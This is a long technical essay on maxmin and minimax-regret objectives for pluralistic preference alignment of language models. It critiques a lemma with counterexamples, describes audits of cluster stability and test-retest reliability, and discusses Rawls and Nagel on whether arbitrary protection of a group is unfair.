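$$\nu_u(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_u(x)}, \qquad Z_u(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the policy the group would get if training used only that group's reward. The normalizer $Z_u(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Entropy, $-\sum_y \nu_u \log \nu_u$, measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and 0.69 for an even split between two responses, the maximum for two. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest reward under the maxmin policy has the Gibbs distribution with the highest entropy, averaged over prompts.

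This seems plausible at first, because a group with flat rewards has a spread-out Gibbs distribution. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference, cluster 1's distribution is 88/12 (entropy 0.37) and cluster 2's is 40/60 (entropy 0.67). The lemma would therefore select cluster 2, which does have the larger protective weight.

Adding a constant to a cluster's rewards multiplies the numerator and the normalizer of its Gibbs distribution by the same factor, so the distribution and its entropy don't change. If we add 2 to cluster 2's rewards, its average is at least 1.8 under every policy, while cluster 1's can't exceed 1. Cluster 1 is then always the worst off, but cluster 2 still has the higher entropy, so the lemma can't be true for reward functions in general.

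Two steps in the proof account for this. Each group's average reward less the KL penalty is equal to

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_u(x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_u).$$

The proof drops the term with $Z_u$. That would be harmless when choosing a policy for one group, because $Z_u$ doesn't depend on the policy. But $Z_u$ differs between groups, so it affects which group is lowest.

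Without that term, the worst-off group would be the one with the largest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_u)$. Since the policy is the same for everyone, this is also the group with the largest cross-entropy, $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \nu_u(y \mid x)]$, which measures how improbable the policy's responses are under the group's distribution. The proof replaces this cross-entropy with the entropy of $\nu_u$, which averages the same logarithm over responses drawn from $\nu_u$ instead of responses drawn from $\pi$.

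The second step can fail even when the first is harmless. For example, three groups could have Gibbs distributions over A and B of 90/10, 10/90 and 50/50, with $\beta = 1$, an even reference and offsets that make every normalizer equal one. By symmetry, the maxmin policy produces A and B equally often. The two opposed groups then each have an average reward of −0.51, while the 50/50 group, which has the highest entropy, also has the highest average reward, at zero.

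The lemma's conclusion follows if the average of $\log Z_u$ is the same for every group and the group with the highest entropy also has the highest cross-entropy under the final policy. When the first condition holds and the groups' distributions differ, at least two groups must tie for the lowest reward. If one group alone had the lowest reward, the policy would be that group's own Gibbs distribution, and the group's divergence from the policy would be zero. Every group with a different distribution would then have a positive divergence and so a lower reward, which is a contradiction.

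The conclusion can also be right for reasons the proof doesn't use. Suppose all groups rank the responses the same way and differ only in intensity, so that each group's reward is a positive multiple of one shared function. If that function averages zero under a reference that treats all responses equally, the group with the flattest reward has both the lowest average and the highest entropy. Choosing the wrong group also does the least harm in this case, because the groups agree about which responses are better.

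The AAAI version repeats the lemma but doesn't include a proof. Its remark about linear rewards doesn't make the lemma true. One counterexample uses the feature that is 0 for A and −2 for B, with the same weights as before. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference, the maxmin policy writes A 88% of the time, and the average rewards are −0.24 for cluster 1 and 0.05 for cluster 2. Cluster 1 is the worst off, but cluster 2 has the higher entropy.

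### How many labels it takes to find the lowest group

Mukherjee and colleagues use the lemma to work out how many labels are sufficient for a near-optimal maxmin policy. Their total is the larger of two numbers. One is the usual requirement for learning a good policy, which grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall one is willing to accept. The other is the price of the maxmin objective, the number of labels needed to identify the worst-off group. Leaving out factors for the number of features, the coverage of the data and the confidence level, it is

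$$N_{\text{maxmin}} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(\frac{\log |\mathcal{Y}| + 2}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)^4$$

when the gap is large. Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest difference in entropy between the group identified as worst off and any other. Halving the gap multiplies the requirement by 16.

"Large" here means a gap of more than about three quarters of the maximum possible entropy, when the number of responses is very large. Most real groups would have smaller gaps, for which the formula is more complicated. Mukherjee and colleagues describe its growth as roughly the same fourth power, but it grows somewhat faster. Halving the gap from a fifth of the maximum entropy to a tenth multiplies the requirement by about 40.

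The theorem has the same problem as the lemma. Its proof shows that with enough labels the estimated entropies are close to the true ones, and then uses the lemma to conclude that the training serves the right group. At most, this establishes how many labels are enough to find the group with the highest entropy. More labels can't remove an offset, whatever the size of the gap.

Similar groups are still harder to tell apart, and showing this doesn't require the lemma. Suppose some convention has fixed the offsets. Latham and Moharrami extend the square-root error bound for linear rewards to a policy's average reward, even when the policy was trained on the same labels. If two clusters' estimated averages differ by more than the sum of their bounds, their order is correct with high probability. Separating two clusters whose true averages differ by $g$ then takes a number of labels proportional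 to $1/g^2$.

Training tends to close the gap between clusters that this test relies on. In the example, the maxmin policy makes the two averages equal, so no amount of data could show which cluster is lower. The cluster logged as lowest at the last update would therefore be close to arbitrary. The protective weights are more informative because they record how much each cluster counted in training over the whole run.

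### Minimax regret

If levels are the problem, one reply is to judge each cluster against the best it could have had. A cluster's regret is

$$R_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_u^*}[r_u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u],$$

where $\pi_u^*$ is the best policy for that cluster alone. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. The offset appears in both terms and cancels, as it did for gains over the reference, but the standard of comparison is now what each cluster could have achieved.

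Regret already appears in the maxmin literature. The shortfall that Chakraborty and colleagues bound in their impossibility theorem is a regret that includes the KL penalty. However, the policy they train maximises the lowest reward level of any cluster rather than minimising regret.

In the two-response example without a penalty, cluster 1's best policy always writes A and cluster 2's always writes B. If a policy writes A with probability $p$, the clusters' regrets are $2(1-p)$ and $0.4p$, which are equal at $p = 0.83$. The table shows how the probability of writing A changes with the inputs under each of the three rules. The reference policy writes A and B equally often except in the last row.

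| Change to the example | Highest minimum reward | Highest minimum gain over the reference | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Add 0.5 to cluster 2's rewards | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Subtract 0.5 from cluster 2's rewards | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Multiply cluster 2's rewards by 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reference writes A 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Minimax regret does not depend on offsets or the reference policy, but it depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. In the fourth row, cluster 2 really holds an 88/12 view, but noise has flattened its estimated reward. The policy would write A half the time with the correct rewards but does so 83% of the time with the flattened ones, so the cluster with noisy labels loses influence. A cluster whose rewards are overestimated gains influence. If cluster 1 were small and its few labels happened to be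 unanimous, its fitted lead for A might be 20 points instead of 2, and the policy would write A 98% of the time.

Dividing each cluster's regret by its largest possible regret would remove the scale and return $p$ to 0.50. Like standardising the rewards, this assumes that everybody's worst outcome is equally bad.

The minimax regret result also depends on which responses are possible. Suppose the policy could write a third response, E, which cluster 2 rewards at 1.2 and cluster 1 at −10. No policy that balances the clusters would use it. But E raises cluster 2's best achievable reward from 0.2 to 1.2, so that cluster's regret becomes $1 + 0.4p$, and minimax regret moves $p$ from 0.83 to 0.42. Maximising the minimum reward would leave $p$ at 0.50. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the related point, about medical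 allocation policies, that a guarantee of low regret for one set of feasible policies generally doesn't carry over to another, whereas an accurate estimate of someone's utilities does.

Finally, minimax regret requires finding each cluster's best policy. Chidambaram and colleagues, who use minimax regret to combine their clusters' policies, assume that EM has correctly identified each cluster's data and that the resulting policies are optimal for the true rewards. Both assumptions can fail. A poorly trained policy makes its cluster's regret appear smaller than it is. If cluster 1's "best" policy wrote A only 60% of the time, the cluster's regret would appear to be $1.2 - 2p$, and the compromise would move from $p = 0.83$ to $p = 0.50$.

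### Regret in two experiments

Chidambaram and colleagues measured regret on their two simulated datasets, the opinion polls from four countries and the personality phrases. They began with the policies that EM had found for four clusters and compared three ways of serving everybody:

- Regret aggregation trains one new policy. After each round of training, it gives more weight to the labels of clusters with higher regret.
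- Uniform sampling uses the four cluster policies equally often.
- A single policy trains on everybody's labels without any clusters.

Regret below zero counts as zero.

| Dataset and method | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls, regret aggregation | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Opinion polls, uniform sampling | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
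| Opinion polls, single policy | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| Personality, regret aggregation | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| Personality, uniform sampling | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |
| Personality, single policy | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |

Regret aggregation has the smallest largest-regret value on both datasets. Compared with the single policy, it reduces the largest regret by 46% for the opinion polls and by 17% for the personality phrases. In the personality data, it leaves cluster 4 slightly worse off than the single policy does, a trade-off one would expect from a rule based on the largest regret.

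Reweighting the clusters may not be the main cause of the improvement. According to the pseudocode and the listed settings, a cluster's weight is proportional to $e^{0.01R}$, where $R$ is its regret, so a cluster with a regret of 3.44 gets only 3.5% more weight than one with no regret. Even if the weights compounded over all 20 rounds, as they do in the usual version of this algorithm, the ratio would only reach about two. With equal weights, every annotator counts the same, as when training a single policy. The 20 rounds also used 160,000 labels, more than three passes through the 48,000 in the opinion data. Chidambaram and colleagues don't list separate settings for the single policy, so some of the improvement could come from longer training.

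Zero regret also doesn't show that a cluster got the best possible policy. For the opinion polls, cluster 4 has no regret even under uniform sampling. Uniform sampling mixes four policies, including cluster 4's own, so the other three must on average score at least as well as that one by cluster 4's reward. This can happen without any error, because EM finds the best policy after the KL penalty, while the regret leaves the penalty out. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, cluster 1's own policy writes A 88% of the time, and a policy that always writes A gives cluster 1 a higher reward. Another possible explanation is that cluster 4's policy was undertrained.

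The table gives one figure per method and cluster, with no spread across seeds. The researchers calculated regret from the clusters' estimated rewards, although they knew the simulated users' true preferences and could have used those. For the opinion polls, they treat the four clusters as the four countries and conclude that only Mexico has any regret, but they don't report how many users from each country were in each cluster. The personality data had three true types and four clusters, so the largest regret there, 3.44, belongs to a cluster that may not correspond to any true type.

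## Testing whether a protected cluster is a value position

A value position is a pattern of preference that the same people hold over time and across questions. A poor starting point, a run of mistaken labels or an arbitrary reward offset can also give a cluster the lowest reward, even if it doesn't represent a value position. Developers can check for these causes one at a time. The easiest checks use only existing labels, but the most informative ones require going back to the annotators.

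### Who is protected, and how often

The audit begins by refitting the clusters and reward models many times. Some refits should change only the random seed. Others should also use a bootstrap sample of annotators, drawn with replacement from the original ones. Each sampled annotator should keep all their labels, because the procedure assigns annotators, not individual labels, to clusters.

A bootstrap sample of 100 annotators leaves out about 37 of them, so clustering the sample doesn't assign those 37 to a cluster. For k-means, Yu, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *Bootstrapping estimates of stability for clusters, observations and model selection*, assign everyone, including people left out of the sample, to the cluster with the nearest refitted centre. With preference labels, the equivalent is to assign each omitted annotator to the refitted reward model that best explains their labels.

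Every annotator then has a status in every run. If $P_r$ is the set of people in the protected cluster in run $r$, the share of the $R$ runs in which annotator $i$ is protected is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}[\,i \in P_r\,].$$

When clusters tie for the lowest reward, adding up protective weights is better than adding up zeros and ones. An annotator whose cluster has a weight of 5/6 in one run would count as 0.83 for that run.

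Training a policy in every run would take a lot of compute. As an approximation, one can sample a fixed set of responses from the reference model, score them with each run's reward models, and solve for the weights on that set. The approximation gets worse if the trained policy would favor responses that the reference model rarely produces.

The audit should also record how often each annotator stays in their original cluster, because an annotator can lose protection without changing cluster. Yu and colleagues define the stability of a single observation this way. They also offer a measure that doesn't require matching clusters between runs, which is the Jaccard overlap between the clusters containing a given annotator in two runs.

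Refitting with a new seed or a new sample does not test the labels. In the earlier simulation with no true minority, the same 16 or so people could be protected in nearly every run because refitting leaves their mistaken labels in place.

### Overlap cluster by cluster

The next step is to measure each cluster's stability separately. Christian Hennig proposed a method for this in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007) because one clustering can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters. His method clusters the original data and many bootstrap samples, then matches each original cluster to the most similar cluster in each sample. The original cluster's stability is its average Jaccard overlap with those matches.

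R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for Hennig's software, recommends 100 samples and gives these guidelines:

| Average overlap | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 or more | What a valid, stable cluster should reach |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | A pattern in the data, but with very doubtful membership |
| Below 0.6 | Not to be trusted |

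In a single sample, an overlap of 0.5 or less counts as the cluster having dissolved.

These thresholds are much harder for a small cluster to meet, since replacing one member of a five-person cluster lowers its score to 0.67. Resampling can also leave out much of a small group. If five of 100 annotators belong to a minority, about a quarter of bootstrap samples will include two or fewer of those five. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a very small cluster is an artifact.

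Hennig's matching also introduces a bias in the other direction, because picking the largest overlap each time tends to overstate stability. Yu and colleagues point out that the matching isn't one-to-one, so two original clusters can both be matched to the same refitted cluster.

### Reading ten runs

Suppose 12 annotators, A to L, form three clusters in the original fit: A–D, J–L, and the other five. The table shows ten invented refits. It omits the cluster of everyone else, which is never the lowest.

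| Run | Cluster matching A–D | Overlap | Cluster matching J–L | Overlap | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | 1.00 | J K L | 1.00 | A B C D |
| 2 | A B C D | 1.00 | H J K | 0.50 | A B C D |
| 3 | A B C E | 0.60 | G J K | 0.50 | A B C E |
| 4 | A B C D | 1.00 | J L | 0.67 | A B C D |
| 5 | A B C D | 1.00 | H J L | 0.50 | H J L |
| 6 | A B C D E | 0.80 | G J L | 0.50 | A B C D E |
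| 7 | A B C | 0.75 | I K L | 0.50 | A B C |
| 8 | A B C D | 1.00 | G K L | 0.50 | G K L |
| 9 | A B C F | 0.60 | H K L | 0.50 | A B C F |
| 10 | A B C | 0.75 | I J K | 0.50 | I J K |

The A–D cluster has an average overlap of 0.85, which makes it highly stable by Hennig's guidelines. The J–L cluster averages 0.57, too low to trust.

A, B and C are together in all ten runs but protected in only seven. Their membership is stable, so the problem is in how the method compares reward levels, and the developer should look at how it sets the offsets. D is a borderline member, in the cluster in six runs and protected in four. J, K and L are protected in two runs each. Their cluster is protected in three runs, but it contains a different trio each time, and any two of the trios share only one person. All 12 annotators are protected in at least one run.

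Ten runs are enough for an example but not for an audit. If seven of ten runs protect A, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share is 40% to 89%. If 70 of 100 runs protect A, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%.

These counts are still needed when clustering begins from a fixed starting point. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* starts k-means from centres supplied by a rule-based classifier, which gives the same clusters every time. Only its check with 50 random starts, described earlier, shows how much the result depends on those centres. A maxmin study could report the same kind of check for its protected cluster.

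### Stable cuts through a continuum

High overlap doesn't show that the population contains separate groups. *Evaluation of Structure and Reproducibility of Cluster Solutions Using the Bootstrap* (Dolnicar and Leisch, 2009) demonstrates this with invented mobile phone customers, who range from people wanting a cheap, basic phone to people willing to pay for a sophisticated one. Plotted by price and features, the customers form a single elongated cloud with no gap. K-means still divides each new sample in nearly the same places when it is set to find two or three clusters. With seven clusters, only the two at the extremes are stable.

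Clustering divides an elongated cloud of data points in much the same way each time because the cloud has a long axis. When Dolnicar and Leisch asked for four clusters in a circular cloud, which has no long axis, the result depended on the starting points. They call clustering "reproducible" when it gives stable results without real gaps between the groups, and reserve "natural" for groups with a real gap between them. In their survey of 198 marketing managers, more than two thirds believed that clustering finds segments only where distinct ones exist.

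Training can also raise the agreement between seeds. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2025) trained neural networks to predict the activity of neurons, and added a term to the training objective that pulls neurons with similar behavior into clusters. In the mouse visual cortex, this doubled the adjusted Rand index between seeds. If distinct cell types existed there, the researchers would have expected agreement to peak at a particular number of clusters. It didn't, and they concluded that the neurons probably form a continuum. The same method reached an index of 0.96 in the marmoset retina, where biologists had already established the cell types.

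People's preferences may well form a continuum. The annotators at one end could still hold a real value position, so a lack of gaps is no reason to dismiss it. But the cluster's boundary is arbitrary. Two annotators with nearly identical views can fall on opposite sides of it, and the maxmin objective then counts only one of them among the worst off.

### New labels from the same people

If a cluster formed by chance, its reward model will predict its training labels well and new ones badly. Developers can test for this by holding out some of each annotator's labels before clustering, then comparing how well the cluster's reward model and a single model trained on all annotators predict the held-out labels.

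The table shows the results of this check on the earlier simulation of 100 people, with five labels each and no weights for cluster size. "Return" means that five more labels would put the person in the minority cluster again.

| True minority members | Training labels on the minority's side | New labels, cluster members | New labels, everyone | Cluster members who return | Everyone placed there |
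|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 30% | 30% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% | 32% | 31% | 20% |
| 20 | 71% | 52% | 38% | 54% | 30% |

The training labels look similar in all three cases. On new labels, the cluster with no true minority members exactly matches the rest of the population, while the cluster drawn from a true minority of 20 clearly differs from the rest of the population.

A cluster can fail the test even when the minority is real. With 20 true members, the cluster's model gives the minority's side a probability of 71%, but the members choose it only 52% of the time. Because of this overconfidence, the cluster's model has an average loss of 0.77 on new labels, compared with 0.73 for the single model, even though the cluster's model picks the preferred side slightly more often. A fair comparison would measure accuracy as well as loss, or rescale the rewards on a separate set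 of labels before measuring loss. The single model also has more training data, so it helps to include models trained on random groups of the same size as the cluster.

Shashidhar and colleagues found a gain of about one percentage point with real annotators, which by this test is little evidence that the annotators in their two clusters held different positions.

Held-out labels from the same session are also limited, because an annotator who is tired or has misread the instructions will have the same problem when producing them.

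### Asking again later

To separate a passing state from a lasting preference, the developer has to ask the same people the same questions again. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives a good reason to do this on subjective tasks. Although we don't expect people to agree on a favorite flavor of ice cream, we expect each person to give much the same answer when asked twice.

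*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% test-retest agreement among real participants after three days. The 95% confidence interval would run from 57% to 77% if the comparisons were independent, but the true uncertainty is larger because they came from only ten people. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and used only the 291 clear ones to train and test their reward model. In a maxmin method, such a filter would remove more labels from a group whose preferences are real but mild.

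Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, the dataset of scored model responses, for accidental repeats and found 683 pairs of near-duplicate items that one person had rated twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. They report an average difference of 23.7 points across all the pairs, which is hard to reconcile with that count. Even if every consistent pair differed by almost 15 points, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by nearly 59 on average. The researchers examined 44 exact repeats closely, and those differed by an average of 35. The two figures may describe different sets of pairs.

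Answers can also change because people learn to use the scale. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had two annotators rescore the subjectivity of 250 texts. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their own old scores, and more strongly, at 0.68, with the other annotator's new scores. If a cluster disappears on retesting for this reason, its members may have read the question differently at first.

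The order of the responses also matters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed annotators some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses reversed, and found high consistency. The annotators were judging similarity, though, not preference. For preference labels, reversing the order exposes people who habitually choose the response on the left. A reward model's input contains only the text, so this habit normally acts as noise. But if one language model's answers always appear on the left, the habit will look like a preference for that model's style.

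These studies measured whether people repeat individual answers. A maxmin audit must establish whether they return to the same cluster, which also depends on how many labels they give. In the simulation with 20 true minority members, the minority clusters from the two sessions have an overlap of 0.37, which would count as dissolved under Hennig's guidelines. With 25 labels per session, the overlap is 0.85. When labels are few, a better test is whether members return to the cluster more often than other people are assigned to it, which the last two columns of the simulation table compare.

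### Descriptions that members recognize

Someone should also be able to say what the cluster's members want. The developer can write a short description, such as "prefers direct criticism to reassurance", and ask members to pick it out from a list that also describes the other clusters. Asking only whether the description fits isn't enough, because people readily accept vague statements about themselves.

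Annotators' own reasons for their choices can help with the wording. But *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites work in which such reasons gave useful context without settling whether a label was an error or a real disagreement. People may also give a principled reason for a choice they made out of habit.

The description should then predict choices on topics left out of the clustering. For example, people who prefer direct criticism of their essays should also prefer it for their business plans and cooking. Ghafouri and colleagues list such coherence among the usual signs of a genuine preference, along with success in predicting what people do. If the pattern fails on new topics, the members may still hold a real but narrow view, which the maxmin policy should not extend to other subjects.

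Polis, an online system for collecting opinions, makes the descriptive part easier. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people with similar votes. The statements that most distinguish a group describe it in participants' own words.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis in Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in drafting principles for a language model with public input. About 1,000 Americans cast around 38,000 votes, and Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups. The project favored statements with support in both groups. Polis scores this shared support by estimating the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplying the shares.

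The score depends on who is in each group, so dividing the same participants differently can reverse the ranking of two statements. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 75% of all participants agree with the first statement and 72% with the second. If the second statement has 72% support in both groups, it scores 0.52. The first scores 0.56 if it has 75% support in both groups, but 0.50 if it has 100% in one and 50% in the other.

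Anthropic's announcement of the project doesn't report whether the same groups reappeared with resampled participants or in a second round of voting. This would have been worth checking, because participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average. Unstable groups would affect the results less where there is broad agreement, which Anthropic found on most statements, because a statement that nearly everyone supports scores well however participants are grouped.

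### Clusters ordered by how often people say yes

A cluster that is stable, reappears on retesting and persists across topics can still reflect how people answer questions more than what they value. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) is a useful case, although its method doesn't use a maxmin objective. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues clustered people who had labelled tweets as sexist or not, then trained a separate language model to imitate each cluster.

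They described each annotator by three numbers: how often the person answered yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly their answers were split between yes and no. The last number follows entirely from the first. K-means sorted the 348 English annotators into these clusters:

| English cluster | Annotators | Average yes rate | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 22% | 87% |
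| 2 | 224 | 44% | 87% |
| 3 | 49 | 64% | 72% |

The number of clusters was partly the researchers' choice. They used the silhouette score, which is higher when people are close to their own cluster and far from the others. The score was highest with three clusters for English, but with two for the 390 Spanish annotators (0.47, against 0.35 for three). The researchers still used three for Spanish, because using two put people with yes rates from 7% to 89% in the same cluster. Three clusters also matched the English design. Using three is sensible for building models that answer yes at different rates, but it isn't evidence that the Spanish annotators hold three positions.

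The clusters also depended on the choice of features. When Mohammadi and colleagues left out the yes rate and again formed three clusters, the adjusted Rand index between the new and old partitions was 0.71 for English and only 0.14 for Spanish. Reseeding would not reveal this dependence, because every seed uses the same features.

A high yes rate could reflect a moral threshold, since some people count a mildly demeaning joke as sexist and others don't. It could also reflect a response style, a tendency to answer yes whatever the question is. Or it could come from the tweets, because the English annotators worked in 58 groups of six and each group labelled its own set of about 57 tweets. Someone who received more sexist tweets would answer yes more often, even with the same threshold as everyone else.

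There is a sign that cluster membership depends partly on which tweets an annotator saw. All six annotators who labeled one set of 57 tweets belong to Cluster 1. If membership were unrelated to the tweets, the chance of this happening in at least one of the 58 annotator groups would be about one in 200. These six may have seen few sexist tweets. Comparing each person's yes rate with that of the other five in their group would remove most of this effect.

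The existing labels could also help distinguish annotators with a low threshold for sexism from those who habitually answer yes. Both give extra yes answers, but annotators with a low threshold should do so mostly on tweets that divide the other annotators, while habitual yes-sayers would also do so on tweets where the other five all said no. New questions would give stronger evidence. If annotators were asked whether a tweet is acceptable, those with a low threshold should often answer no, while yes-sayers should still answer yes. If they were asked an unrelated question, such as whether the tweet mentions a place, only the yes-sayers should give extra yes answers.

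Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant link between the English clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The clusters could still reflect a moral threshold, since people of the same background often disagree about what is sexist. Demographic data therefore can't settle whether the clusters reflect one.

The held-out results also don't show whether the clusters are value positions. The models trained to imitate the English clusters scored 73, 86 and 81 out of 100 on their own cluster's labels for test tweets, while the same language model without that training scored 66, 63 and 49. The study has no model trained on everybody's labels, so the gain could come from learning the task in general. The clustering also used each test annotator's yes rate on the test tweets. A model that labels many tweets yes would therefore match a cluster of people grouped by how often they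 answered yes, whatever their reasons.

Training can exaggerate a cluster's position even when the cluster is real. When the researchers trained each model further on only the tweets where the clusters disagreed, the Cluster 1 model labeled 1.5% of test tweets "yes" and the Cluster 3 model labeled 95% "yes". The annotators in those clusters averaged 22% and 64%. A majority vote of the three models still matched the annotators' majority 87% of the time, so the problem didn't show in the combined score. Including examples on which the clusters agreed brought the models' rates back to 23% and 55%.

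## Whether arbitrary protection is unfair

Suppose a protected cluster passes all of these checks, but a different seed would have protected another minority that also passes them. In the earlier example, the seed determines whether the maxmin objective protects people who like short answers or people who like a casual tone. Is this unfair to the group that loses out?

### Rawls on drawing the line

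The best-known argument for judging an arrangement by its worst-off members comes from the political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. Under his difference principle, social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Rawls thinks it "impossible to avoid a certain arbitrariness" in deciding who the least advantaged are. They could be everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. He expects either definition to include the people who matter most.

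Rawls's acceptance of an ad hoc line may not justify accepting a random seed in a maxmin method, because his two lines are cuts on the same scale. If one covers the poorest 15% and the other the poorest 20%, everyone in the smaller group is also in the larger one, so the choice affects only people near the line. Changing the seed can change the scale, from length to tone in the example. When the split is by tone, even a strong dislike of long answers doesn't put someone in the casual cluster.

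Rawls also limits which positions count, because farmers could be divided into dairy farmers, wheat farmers and so on indefinitely, and no workable theory could weigh the claims of every such group. He counts what he calls starting places, which affect people from birth and shape their prospects in life. For most people these are equal citizenship and a place in the distribution of income and wealth. Sex, race and culture also count where basic rights depend on them, but positions that people enter voluntarily generally don't. Rawls compares positions by their rights, opportunities, income and wealth, because he thinks reasonable people can accept these as a public measure but couldn't agree on how to measure happiness.

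An estimated cluster has few of these features. Its members may not know it exists, and it may not reappear in the next run. Its welfare is measured by a reward level, which depends on an arbitrary offset. A taste for short answers hardly affects anyone's prospects in life. A cluster that matched a cultural minority would be closer to what Rawls had in mind, but then the developer could ask annotators about their culture instead of inferring a group from their labels.

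Rawls points out that his principle needs relatively little measurement. Once we know which position is lowest, it doesn't matter how far below the others it is. This is convenient when the lowest position is easy to find, but with estimated clusters it isn't, and a mistake about which one is lowest gives all the priority to the wrong people.

### People or outlooks

Rawls compares groups, but Thomas Nagel compares individuals. In his 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*, he imagines a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to a city would get the disabled child treatment, while moving to a suburb would benefit the healthy child more. Nagel thinks that helping the disabled child is still more urgent, and that adding another healthy child wouldn't change this. He generalizes the idea by considering each option from every person's point of view and choosing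 the option that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. This amounts to a maxmin objective in which every cluster has one member.

If claims belong to individuals, a cluster is only a way to estimate what its members want. When the cluster disappears in the next run, the same people still have the same claims, and at least one of the runs estimated those claims badly.

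Measurement error can still be unfair if it falls mainly on certain people. In the earlier 95/5 simulation with five labels per annotator, clustering with weights for cluster size misassigned 83% of the minority but only 0.2% of the majority. A minority member could reasonably object to a procedure with those error rates, even though nobody designed it to disadvantage them.

Even when clusters are perfectly stable, the objective can fail individuals, because it depends only on each cluster's average. Nagel notes the same feature in Rawls's principle, since a social class's average expectations don't reflect conflicts of interest within the class. Suppose three members of a cluster have a reward of 0.9 and the fourth has −0.7, on a common scale, while everyone in another cluster has 0.4. The first cluster averages 0.5, so the objective protects the second, although the worst-off person is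 in the first.

A low reward doesn't necessarily indicate an urgent claim. Nagel cites an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which someone would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. However much he prefers the monument, his claim to help with it is weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat. Reward models learn only from preferences, so they can't distinguish a strong preference from an urgent claim.

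The alternative is to say that the outlook itself has a claim to protection. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argued in 2008 that a democracy can represent discourses, meaning shared ways of understanding an issue, as well as persons and groups. This idea is appealing because an outlook that few people hold may contain a consideration that everyone else has missed, and losing it would be bad even if none of its holders were badly off. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern when they ask which value perspectives training amplifies, suppresses or erases, but they don't argue that a perspective has a claim apart from the people who hold it.

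If outlooks have a claim to protection, stability should be tested differently. A cluster could replace half its members between runs while its reward model still ranked the same responses higher. The Jaccard overlap would be low, but the outlook would still be protected. To detect a real loss of protection, one would compare the reward models' predictions on a fixed set of response pairs. If those also change from run to run, the cluster may not represent any outlook with a claim to protection. But instability alone doesn't prove this, since some annotators consistently prefer short answers and others a casual tone, whichever group a run finds.

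Demographic groups are easier to identify, but their members don't necessarily share an outlook. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate language models' responses. They measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Some of the disagreement is presumably noise, but the figures give little reason to think any of these groups has a single view of toxicity.

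The individual view seems easier to defend, because when an outlook loses protection, the harm falls on the people who hold it or might have learned from it. Most of those people are users who never labelled anything, and the annotators stand in for them. So even on the individual view, which responses a cluster's reward model scores highly may matter more than which annotators are in the cluster.

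### When one choice applies everywhere

Choosing arbitrarily between people with equal claims doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) discusses patients whose predictions depend on which of several equally good medical models a hospital uses. It draws on an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman that isolated arbitrary decisions aren't wrong in themselves.

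Suppose an employer rejects a qualified applicant because of a badly designed screening test. The applicant can complain that the test doesn't serve even the employer's interests, but employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue those interests efficiently. If the employer had used race, or had promised to use different criteria, the discrimination or the broken promise would have wronged the applicant, and the arbitrariness would add nothing to that wrong.

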